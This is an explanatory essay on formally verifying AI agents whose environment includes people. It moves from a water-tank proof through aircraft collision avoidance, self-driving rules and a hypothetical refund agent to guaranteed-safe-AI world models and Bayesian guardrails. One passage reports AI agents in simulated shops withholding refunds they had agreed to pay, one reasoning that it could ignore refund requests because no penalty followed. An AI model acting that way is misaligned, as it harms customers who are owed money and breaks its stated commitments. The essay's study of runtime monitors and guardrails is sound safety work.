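# What can replace a physical plant model when verifying AI systems that act among people

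## What a plant model contributes to a guarantee

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise requirement. Engineers use it on computer chips, operating systems and other systems where a fault that testing misses can be very expensive. If the system is a controller, which repeatedly takes measurements and acts on them, a proof about the controller alone is of little use. Whether a thermostat keeps a room warm, for example, also depends on the heater, the walls and the weather. Control engineers call the controlled system the plant, and a plant model describes mathematically how the plant and its surroundings respond to the controller's actions.

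Language agents are AI systems that use a language model to take actions through tools and messages. They now work in customer service, healthcare and software engineering, and some of their actions are irreversible. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of such agents, and finds no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task. One obstacle is that an agent's surroundings consist largely of people, and nobody has a plant model of people. Researchers have proposed several replacements. A replacement has to do the same job as a plant model, which can be illustrated with a water tank.

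### A tank with a proof

A simple example is a tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at an uncontrolled rate between 0 and 3 litres a second. A drain removes 4 litres a second when open and nothing when closed. Every 10 seconds a controller reads the level, opens the drain if the level is above 60 litres, and otherwise closes it.

The level $x$ is the state of the system. The drain rate $u$ is the control input, which the controller sets. The inflow $d$ is a disturbance outside the controller's control, and the range from 0 to 3 is the disturbance set. The dynamics are the rule for how the state changes, here $\dot{x} = d - u$, which means the level rises at the rate of inflow minus outflow. The unsafe set is every level above 100.

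To prove that the tank never overflows, we can use an invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave once inside. Here, the set is all levels of at most 90 litres. If the level is 60 litres or less at a reading, the drain stays closed for 10 seconds and at most 30 litres run in, so the level stays at or below 90. If the level is above 60 but no more than 90, the drain opens and removes at least 1 litre a second more than the stream brings in, so the level falls. In both cases the level is at most 90 litres at the next reading and the same argument applies, so a tank that starts at or below 90 never reaches 100.

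Larger problems have the same shape. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) has it in a current general form, with dynamics

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u + p(x)d,$$

where $x$ may now be a long list of quantities. The task is to find a feasible control signal that keeps the state inside a constraint set at all times, whatever signal the disturbance traces out within its own set. The tank is the case $f = 0$, $g = -1$, $p = 1$.

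Now suppose a storm raises the stream to 5 litres a second just after a reading of 60, while the drain is closed. The level reaches 100 after 8 seconds, and water runs over the rim for 2 seconds before the controller takes its next reading. The proof is still valid, but it covers only streams of at most 3 litres a second.

An open drain would only have delayed the overflow, because the tank would still have gained a litre every second. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) studies how far a disturbance set can grow before no controller can keep the state within bounds. The limit for the tank is an inflow of 4 litres a second. The existing rule still works up to that rate, since 60 litres plus 10 seconds of inflow comes to no more than 100. The assumed bound of 3 could therefore have been too low by a litre a second without causing an overflow, though the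 figure of 90 in the proof would have been false.

### Every guarantee is conditional

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the general form of a verification theorem for an agent: "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." A proof of this form is a conditional guarantee, and in practice the condition is easy to overlook. According to *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), guarantees like the tank's have traditionally depended on an implicit assumption that the estimated disturbance bound is correct everywhere in the state space.

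Software that controls nothing physical has the same weakness. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, many of them serious, including some that crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. In more than eight months of searching, they found none in the verified protocols themselves. The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the thin layer of code connecting the verified part to everything else, and they came from violated assumptions.

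### What the model may leave open

The tank's proof covered every case the model allowed, so it didn't depend on how likely an inflow of 3 litres a second was, or on whether the stream ran steadily or in bursts. This kind of modelling is nondeterministic, meaning that it lists what may happen without assigning probabilities. It is useful when we know the limits of an environment's behaviour but not how it usually behaves within them.

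Designers can leave the controller open in the same way. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, work with a tank whose controller picks the net flow $f$, and their model does not fix how. It lets $f$ be any number at all and then discards the choices that fall outside

$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m - x}{\varepsilon},$$

where $m$ is the maximum level and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between two decisions. The upper limit means that the water added before the next decision cannot exceed the room left in the tank. One proof then covers every controller that keeps to the limits, including controllers nobody has written yet.

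The disturbance set also does not have to match the real stream. A proof for flows of 0 to 3 litres a second still holds if the stream never exceeds 2. A plant model can therefore be crude, as long as it allows every behaviour that can really occur, even if it also allows some that can't. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation, and a safety proof about it carries over to the world because the world's behaviour is among the cases it covers.

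However, a crude model can make the proof fail even when the real system is safe. If we widen the disturbance set to 0 to 5 out of caution, the proof fails for every possible controller, even on a stream that never floods. The resulting counterexample is spurious, meaning that the model allows a sequence of events that can't happen in reality.

### Checking the model against the world

Verifying a system against a model is a mathematical task. Validating the model means checking whether the real world behaves as the model allows, which only measurements can settle, according to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018). *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) distinguishes building the model right from building the right model. Mitsch and Platzer write that the proved properties hold if the real system fits the model, but that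 nothing is guaranteed if it doesn't.

Mitsch and Platzer's remedy is a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the assumptions and the specification still hold. ModelPlex derives the monitor's conditions from the model by proof, so that passing the check provably means the guarantee applies to the present run. When the check fails, a fallback action takes over. A monitor for the 100-litre tank could flag any rise of more than 30 litres between two readings. At an inflow of 3.5 litres a second, the readings would go from 60 to 95 litres, and the fallback could shut a valve upstream in time. At 5 litres a second, the tank would overflow before the alarm. Mitsch and Platzer state that a guaranteed fallback requires some bound on how far the real dynamics can stray from the model, and that no safety guarantee is possible without one.

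Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, used examples from groundwater and nuclear waste to argue that nobody can establish the truth of a model of an open system, one whose inputs are never completely known. Agreement with earlier measurements only partly confirms such a model, because two errors may cancel, another model may fit equally well, or an input error too small to notice over the period of record may grow over a longer one. This argument applies less strongly to a sound over-approximation than to a forecast, because "between 0 and 3" claims much less than a predicted curve does. The upper bound of 3 is still an empirical claim about an open system, though.

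### Four things a good plant model supplies

The tank's model can support a guarantee because it supplies four things. Whatever replaces such a model for systems that act among people must supply them too, or come with an explanation of how a guarantee can hold without them.

1. Regularities that persist. The equation for the level holds next year as it did last year, so evidence gathered before the controller goes to work still counts afterwards.
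2. An error that one can measure and bound. An engineer can put a flow meter in the stream, compare the readings with the assumed range and add a margin.
3. Indifference to the controller. Opening the drain changes the level, but it changes neither the law by which the level moves nor how hard it rains. The proof already covers a stream that does its worst within the range. It does not cover a range that widens because the controller is there, as when neighbours come to trust the drain and lead their own gutters into the stream.
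4. Variables in which harm can be stated. Overflow is $x > 100$, a condition on a quantity that the model already contains.

Even for rain, the bound on disturbances and the evidence behind it are imperfect. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, and for over 75 years engineers have designed such dams using a disturbance bound called "probable maximum precipitation", defined as the greatest rainfall physically possible at a given place. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper limit, and noted that real storms have exceeded the estimates. Much of the evidence is old and improvised. The measurement for the 1942 storm at Smethport, Pennsylvania, 780 millimetres in four and a half hours, came from a mason jar. Estimates for much of the eastern United States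 depend heavily on how far from Smethport engineers assume such a storm could occur.

The committee recommended a new definition: a depth of rain with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded, for a specified climate period. This replaces an absolute bound with a probability that applies only to that period. The probability is hard to estimate because records cover tens or hundreds of years, while the storms in question occur once in ten thousand to ten million years. Even if every high-hazard dam met a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year, about two a year would still be subject to catastrophic failure.

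The fourth item causes a different problem, because a model can contain the wrong variable. Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can satisfy this requirement by dumping its dirt and collecting it again, since the requirement measures dirt collected rather than the state of the floor. They add that nobody can verify the specification itself, because "desirable" has no separate formal definition to check it against. For a water tank, by contrast, the formula describes the harm almost exactly.

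### A refund agent

Suppose that a shop puts a language agent in charge of refund requests. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up orders, issues refunds and writes replies. The shop wants three properties:

- P1: the agent never refunds more than the customer paid.
- P2: the agent never issues a refund without looking up the order.
- P3: the agent never leads a customer to give up a valid claim.

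P1 and P2 concern records. For P1, the state is the amount paid and the amount refunded so far on each order, and the invariant is that the amount refunded never exceeds the amount paid. If a customer paid $40 and has had $25 back, the software can block any further refund above $15. P2 is a condition on the order of entries in a log. Both proofs can treat the customer as wholly nondeterministic. Assuming that customers may type anything is a sound over-approximation and makes neither property harder to prove, so the proofs need no model of the customer.

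P3 concerns what a person comes to believe and then does. Suppose a kettle arrives cracked, the customer asks for a refund, and the agent looks up the order and replies, wrongly, that opened goods are not refundable. The customer believes it and drops the matter. The log contains a lookup and no refund, so P1 and P2 both hold. Stating the harm requires a variable for the customer's belief and an account of what the customer would have done after a correct reply. A nondeterministic model of the customer does not work here, because a customer who may do anything may also give up after an accurate answer, so a proof would have to treat every reply as a possible cause of failure.

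Agents in simulated shops have kept money they owed. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar, then did not pay because "every dollar matters". In a later test by Andon Labs, covered in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money by leaving refund requests unanswered, since no clear penalty followed. An agent that pays no refunds fully satisfies P1 and P2. These cases fall slightly short of P3 because the customers were simulated and had no beliefs to ask about.

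### People in the environment

Researchers in formal methods raised the problem before language agents existed. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017; first version July 2016) describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of the environment and a property Φ. The later proposal known as guaranteed safe AI also requires an explicit model of the world. In the classic successes of verification, such as device drivers, the interface between S and E is well defined, and an over-approximate, nondeterministic E is usually good enough.

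The three authors expected both conveniences to fail for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. Even if someone could list them, an over-approximate model would probably produce too many spurious bug reports to be useful. For example, a model that lets the other drivers do anything includes the case where they all steer into the car.

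The obvious response is a more precise model of the human, and Seshia and colleagues reviewed the options available at the time. One was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Its accuracy depends on the features the designer picks by hand and on the amount and quality of the data. They asked for guarantees about how accurately such models predict, and wanted the models to represent any uncertainty in the learned parameters.

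They proposed that the designer look for assumptions A about the environment instead of describing it in full. These assumptions should suffice for Φ and be as weak as possible, and the system must be able to monitor them efficiently while it runs. For a car that must keep a minimum distance from other objects, A might concern nearby vehicles, their speeds and an estimate of each driver's intent. They had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases. For driving, they thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to build a system that is correct by construction, and they recommended combining proofs at design time with monitoring and a verified backup.

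Sensors can measure a driver's response as position and speed. The refund agent's assumption for P3 would be something like "a customer with a valid claim does not drop it after an accurate answer", but the shop can observe only whether another message arrives. Silence may mean that the customer is satisfied, discouraged or busy. Driving was easier to model, and by 2016 the Berkeley group was already building models of driver behaviour from experiments with people in driving simulators.

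## Bounded assumptions about a single human response

Some engineers already certify machines whose safety depends on what a person does next. They pick the one response that matters, specify a limit on how slow or weak it may be, and compare that limit with what people do. This avoids modeling the person and is close to what Seshia and colleagues asked for, a weak assumption that can be monitored during operation. Aviation has used this method the longest, and the assumption failed in at least one collision.

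### The pilot in the calculation

Large airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS issues an instruction to climb or descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. The pilot switches off the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand, so the outcome depends on how the pilot responds.

*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes the pilot response that the designers of the system (TCAS) assumed. The pilot does nothing for 5 seconds, then accelerates vertically at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. TCAS projects both a climb and a descent of this kind, assuming the other aircraft continues in a straight line, and advises whichever gives more separation. If both aircraft have TCAS, the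 two units coordinate over a data link to advise opposite directions.

A rate of 1,500 feet a minute is 25 feet a second, and an aircraft accelerating at a quarter of *g* reaches it in about 3 seconds. Twenty-five seconds after an advisory to climb, a pilot who was in level flight and responds as assumed will therefore be about 460 feet higher. Each further second of delay reduces that gain by 25 feet. These are large amounts, since a near mid-air collision means passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

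The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has developed a successor, ACAS X, which chooses its advice from a very large table of scores. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used a hybrid system, a model that combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, to work out when that advice is provably safe. The model's pilot is nondeterministic within limits. During her reaction delay, she may choose any acceleration up to a maximum. After that, she may choose any acceleration of at least a quarter of *g* in the advised direction until she reaches the advised rate.

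That leaves infinitely many possible flight paths, but for an advisory to climb, one of them is the lowest. If $v$ is the present climb rate, $v_{lo}$ the advised rate, $a$ the minimum acceleration and $t$ the time since the pilot reacted, the height gained on the lowest path is

$$h(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{while } t < (v_{lo}-v)/a,\\[4pt] v_{lo}t - \dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards.}\end{cases}$$

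Every other compliant path lies above this one, so an intruder that always stays either more than 100 feet below the path or more than 500 feet to the side of it is safe from all of them. If two aircraft are at the same height and one is flying level when it is told to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, the path gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds, or 10.6 seconds if the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before responding.

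Jeannin and colleagues proved with a theorem prover that advice chosen by this kind of rule never leads to a near mid-air collision, provided the pilot complies. They then compared the rule with the real ACAS X table at 648 billion sample states, which took a computer cluster about eight days. Even after allowing for later corrections to the advice, they found between 32 million and 899 million states where the table's choice failed the test although a provably safe alternative existed. The count depended on the assumed delay and on how sharply the pilot might manoeuvre during it.

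The test is stricter than it needs to be, so not all of these states are dangerous. But some of the table's advice was harmful. In an example from an earlier comparison that left out later corrections to the advice, a climbing aircraft would have passed an intruder safely, but obeying the advice "do not climb" led to a near collision. The ACAS X team had found the same fault in simulation and was already fixing it.

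The proof also assumed that the intruder flies straight. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) let the intruder manoeuvre, but only up to a maximum vertical acceleration. They explain that some such limit is unavoidable, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft.

Engineers can get the limit on the intruder from performance data, because it describes the most an aircraft can do. They can't get the limit on the pilot's own response this way, because the physics of flight doesn't make a pilot react within 5 seconds. That assumption sets a minimum on what a person will do, so it has to rest on training, rules and measurement. Newer proof techniques don't change this. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the ACAS X theorem to show how proofs can survive changes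 to a model, but it still describes the original models as safe under assumptions such as the pilot's reaction time.

### What pilots did

From June 2005 to January 2006, Lincoln Laboratory recorded 1,725 TCAS advisories in the airspace around Boston. Kuchar and Drumm looked at how pilots responded to advisories to climb. Only 13% of the responses met the standard assumption that the pilot begins within 5 seconds and reaches 1,500 feet a minute. In 63%, the pilot moved in the right direction but more slowly or less forcefully. In the other 24%, the pilot moved in the opposite direction. A proof based on the standard response would have covered at most 13% of these encounters.

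A quarter of pilots would not necessarily fly the wrong way in a real emergency. In good weather, controllers around Boston often let pilots keep their distance from other aircraft by eye, and aircraft approaching parallel runways can set off TCAS while in plain view of each other. Kuchar and Drumm believe that some of the pilots who moved the wrong way had seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need the advice. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, point out a related weakness in the pilot models used in simulations. These models can underestimate the risk of collision because they apply the same response behaviour to every encounter, regardless of its geometry or any earlier alerts.

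TCAS is still very useful when a pilot doesn't respond as assumed. In simulations of European airspace where both aircraft had TCAS and both pilots responded properly, the risk of a near mid-air collision was 2% of the risk without TCAS. If one of the pilots didn't respond, it was 23%, more than ten times as high.

In the worst case, a pilot does the opposite of what a TCAS instruction requires. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet were on a collision course at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, the Tupolev's crew got a TCAS instruction to climb, and the Boeing's crew got one to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about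 35 seconds later, killing all 71 people on board.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigator BFU, shows that even the crew that followed its advisory was slower than the assumed pilot. The Boeing's pilot switched off the autopilot about 2 seconds after the advisory, well within the allowed delay, but the aircraft took another 12 seconds to reach 1,500 feet a minute. The assumed pilot reaches that rate in about 8 seconds, including the delay.

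TCAS can reverse its advice if an encounter is getting worse, and a reversal could have saved both aircraft. Under the rules of the time, the Tupolev's unit had to start the reversal. That unit calculated separation as if the Tupolev were climbing as advised, and until the last few seconds the calculated separation was sufficient. The designers had used the same assumption about the pilot to choose the advice and to judge whether it was working, so the unit couldn't detect that the assumption was false.

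The pilots also had conflicting instructions, and nobody had clearly required the response that the designers relied on. In the Tupolev's operations manual, seeing other aircraft and obeying air traffic control were the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS was an additional instrument. International rules left pilots free to use their own judgement. BFU concluded that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere follow its advice without delay.

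The European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol proposed a fix to TCAS that works like the runtime monitors described by Mitsch and Platzer. TCAS would check whether the aircraft's recent vertical motion fit the advice and, if it didn't, would predict from the actual rate of climb or descent instead of the assumed one. The proposal also dropped a rule that had blocked reversals between aircraft less than 100 feet apart vertically. Lincoln Laboratory simulated encounters in which one of two pilots ignored the advice. The change increased separation in 92% of the cases it affected. It turned a near collision into a safe pass in 22% of them and caused a near collision in 2%.

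TCAS version 7.1, whose standard dates from 2008, included an improved reversal rule. It also replaced the spoken advice "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because pilots had sometimes responded to the old wording by moving the wrong way. The engineers changed the message so that pilots would be more likely to behave as assumed.

According to *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, Eurocontrol counts pilots' failure to follow advisories among Europe's five main operational safety hazards. One assessment based on radar data found that the share of advisories pilots were following after 12 seconds had improved markedly. But pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly, and the proportion of excessive reactions had doubled.

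### The driver ahead

Car makers face the same problem with less help from training. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. The simplest rule sets how far a car must stay behind the one in front.

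Suppose the rear car travels at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The front car may brake at any rate up to $b_{\max}$. The rear car needs a response time $\rho$, during which it may accelerate at up to $a$, and it then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as allowed while the rear car speeds up for the whole response time and then brakes as gently as allowed. The safe distance is how much further the rear car travels than the front car before both have stopped:

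$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the half second before it brakes, the rear car covers up to 10.25 metres and reaches up to 21 metres a second. It then needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car can stop in 25 metres, so the safe distance is 40.4 metres.

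The rest of the proof is an induction over time. As long as the gap is safe, the rear car may drive as it likes. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must start braking within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The safe distance is defined so that the rear car can't hit the front car during this manoeuvre, and the same argument applies from the next safe moment. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of these rules, explains that no real car could carry out the strategy without an allowance for response time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule and a similar one for cars driving towards each other.

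If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 22.2 metres and the safe distance rises to 43.2 metres. A car following at 40.4 metres could then hit it at about 17 km/h, but only if the rear car also does the worst its own limits allow. If the rear car holds its speed during the half second, it stops in time even when the front car brakes at 10 m/s², so cautious assumptions about one's own car can make up for some error in the assumptions about the other driver.

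A limit of 8 m/s² is an assumption about how drivers behave, since many cars can brake harder. A car that stops from 100 km/h in 40 metres, as many modern cars can on a dry road, averages almost 10 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car exceeds the limit. With no limit, the formula treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the distance in the example becomes 65.4 metres. They argue that such distances would prevent a normal flow of traffic, so the limit can't simply be set very high. They want regulators to choose the values, because these determine what each driver may assume about the others.

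IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, sets out the assumptions a safety model for automated driving must make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard they may brake or accelerate and how long they may take to respond. It doesn't prescribe the numbers, so two manufacturers can both follow the standard and assume different values for the same driver.

Ordinary drivers can't be relied on to keep the distances the rules prescribe. Drivers often learn to leave a gap of two seconds, which is 40 metres at 20 metres a second. For a person who takes one second to respond, the formula gives 56.5 metres with the other values unchanged. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no accidents if everyone kept to the assumptions and responded properly, but an automated car shares the road with people who don't. Those people may also drive differently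 around an automated car.

RSS therefore guarantees only that the automated car won't cause an accident, not that it will never be in one. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from steering into it, and a rule that forbade such situations would keep the car out of ordinary traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned to the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Their proof of this guarantee relies on their definition of a proper response and assumes perfect sensing. Narrowing the guarantee makes a proof possible, but people can still be hurt in collisions the automated car didn't cause.

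When two cars approach each other in the same lane, the RSS safe distance assumes that both will brake. With the earlier values and both cars braking at 4 m/s², that distance is 131 metres. If the other driver never brakes, no distance is enough, because a stationary car can still be hit. For a car in front, RSS assumes only a maximum braking rate, but for an oncoming car it must assume a minimum response from the driver, as TCAS does for the pilot.

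### Virtual patients

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted computer simulations in place of animal trials for testing insulin controllers. These controllers read a glucose sensor and adjust an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. Researchers at the Universities of Virginia and Padova had built the simulator, which contained 300 virtual patients divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. Each virtual patient is a set of differential equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body, with its own values for quantities such as sensitivity to insulin.

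This simulator is much closer to a plant model than anything in TCAS or RSS. Its equations describe processes that persist, a sensor measures the result every few minutes, and the main danger is that one variable, glucose, falls below about 70 milligrams per decilitre. But the 300 simulated patients are a sample, and a controller that keeps all of them safe may still fail on a real person who differs from them. The regulator accepted the simulator only as a replacement for animal testing, so developers still had to test their controllers on people.

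The equations also had to be improved as they were used. The first version dealt with single meals, and a version that let a patient's sensitivity to insulin vary over the day took about ten years to appear. A controller that had done well in the first version had not been tested against this variation.

The virtual patients don't make decisions. A real patient may forget to announce a meal, misjudge its size or go for a run, and the simulator includes these only if the tester adds them. The simulator is a precedent for modelling a person's body, but verifying the refund agent requires an assumption about what a person will choose to do.

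### A bound for the refund agent's customer

Property P3 requires that the refund agent never lead a customer to give up a valid claim. The TCAS approach would be to find one customer response that matters and assume a minimum for it. One possible assumption is that a customer with a valid claim takes the next step within seven days of an accurate reply.

The shop can observe this only if the next step is something definite, such as pressing a button marked "continue my claim". It also has to know which claims are valid without relying on the customers who press the button. It could ask staff to judge a sample of claims first, and then count how many customers with valid claims continue after the agent's reply. If 940 out of 1,000 did, the shop might publish an assumption that at most 10% of such customers drop out, and keep measuring to check whether it still holds.

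That would be a claim about a proportion of customers, but P3 uses the word "never", and about 60 of the 1,000 would have lost their money. TCAS handles unresponsive pilots by checking the aircraft's actual motion, and the shop could likewise act when a customer is silent. If the carrier's records show that a parcel never arrived, the agent can pay without waiting for the button. The guarantee then needs no assumption about the customer's persistence. But if a kettle arrived cracked, the customer has the evidence. The shop could pay every such claim without checking it, but that resembles setting no limit on the front car's braking, because it protects everyone with a valid claim at a cost few shops would accept.

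Following the approach behind RSS, the shop could redefine the harm. It could promise that every refusal is accurate and explains how to appeal, and treat a customer who gives up after such a reply as outside its responsibility. This requires a reliable check on the agent's statements but no prediction of the customer's behaviour. The promise would rule out the false statement that opened goods are not refundable, but it would still allow an accurate reply that asks for five photographs, a receipt and a form by post, even if most people with a cracked kettle then gave up.

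The seven-day assumption is also harder to support than the 5-second assumption about the pilot. Airlines can train pilots and require them to follow an advisory, but a shop can't train its customers. The outcome of an advisory is known within a minute. Over seven days, a customer may ask a friend, complain to the bank or forget about the kettle, so the reply is only one of several influences on what the customer does.

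The largest difference is that a language agent normally writes a new reply for every customer. The version of ACAS X that Jeannin and colleagues studied has only 16 possible messages for a pilot facing a single intruder, so engineers can measure the response to each. The shop could also limit its agent to a few fixed replies and measure how many customers give up after each one. But a dropout rate measured for those replies doesn't apply to a new one, because a small change of wording can change what people do, as the makers of TCAS found with "adjust vertical speed".

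## World models that include people

The assumptions about pilots and drivers each covered one response to one kind of event, which is too little for an agent that can write any message. A more ambitious proposal is to model everything that affects safety, including people, and prove that the AI system behaves acceptably within that model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this approach guaranteed safe AI.

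They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss serious failures and the results apply only if real use resembles the test. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal adds three components to an AI system. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The AI system itself can remain a black box, since the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

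Some specifications need no world model. For example, "the agent never writes that opened goods are not refundable" can be checked by reading the agent's messages. Checking that "no customer loses money because of a message" is harder because the outcome depends on what the customer does next. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, where whether advice is harmful depends on facts outside the conversation. Ibuprofen is fine for most people with a headache, but dangerous for someone with a stomach ulcer. The specification could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a black box.

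Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table adds an illustration of each level.

| Level | World model | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. | A refund agent trained on conversations that staff have rated |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A language model that predicts a customer's next message |
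| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which one can test by checking how much credence it gives to models that people have written | Bengio's proposal, described below |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | An epidemic simulator in which epidemiologists have checked every equation |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | A model of an aircraft's motion, derived from mechanics by proof |
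| 5 | None. The proof covers every possible world. | The refund limit P1, which holds whatever the customer does |

Neither level 0 nor level 5 uses a world model. Level 0 relies on assumptions that nobody has written down, while a proof at level 5 requires none. One system can mix levels, with strong models of its machinery and weaker ones of its interactions with people.

### A set of possible customers

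Dalrymple and colleagues expect that many world models will have to include human behaviour. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. Their solution is to model each person nondeterministically, with a set of possible behaviours, each of which may be probabilistic.

This last point helps with the refund agent, for which P3 is unprovable if customers may do anything. Suppose instead that after an accurate reply, each customer with a valid claim drops it with some unknown probability between 0 and 10%. After an inaccurate reply, the probability may be anything from 0 to 100%. If a fraction $q$ of replies is inaccurate, the expected share of valid claims lost is at most

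$$0.1(1-q) + q.$$

To keep this below 12%, the shop has to show that at most 2.2% of replies are inaccurate. The proof relies on the 10% figure holding for every accurate reply the agent might write, including off-putting ones, but it doesn't require an estimate of how many customers are patient or easily discouraged. It also replaces "never" in P3 with a proportion.

The world models in the paper's examples include little human behaviour. The driving example does require models of how other road users behave and of people's preferences and objectives. For a household robot, the specification requires that no human comes to harm, but the world model covers only the layout of homes, the tasks and the robot's own constraints. For a medical adviser, the world model covers the human body and environmental factors but, like the virtual diabetes patients, omits whether the patient follows the advice.

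### Bounding harm with many theories

Hand-written sets are one way to express ignorance about people. Bengio proposes another, which is to learn a probability distribution over many theories of how the world works. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents this as part of Scientist AI, a system that explains observations and doesn't act on its own. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that Bengio has not explicitly defined the scope of the world model, so it may include people's social and mental lives.

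Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out what kind of bound such a system could give. Each theory $\tau$ starts with a prior probability. As data $D$ arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted them well. Each theory also gives a probability of harm, $P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D)$, for a proposed action in its context $x$. The guardrail looks for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic:

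$$\tilde{\tau} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; P(\tau \mid D)\, P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D).$$

The first theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the true theory is among the candidates, with a prior probability above zero. Under these assumptions, after enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability under $\tilde{\tau}$.

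Suppose the refund agent wants to ask a customer for five photographs of a cracked kettle, and three theories predict how customers with valid claims will react.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that the customer gives up | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers see it as a small chore | 70% | 1% | 0.007 |
| Busy customers give up | 25% | 20% | 0.050 |
| Most customers read it as a refusal | 5% | 90% | 0.045 |

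The average over the theories is about 10%. The second theory has the largest product, so the guardrail uses 20%. If the third theory is true, 20% is far too low, and the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed to correct this.

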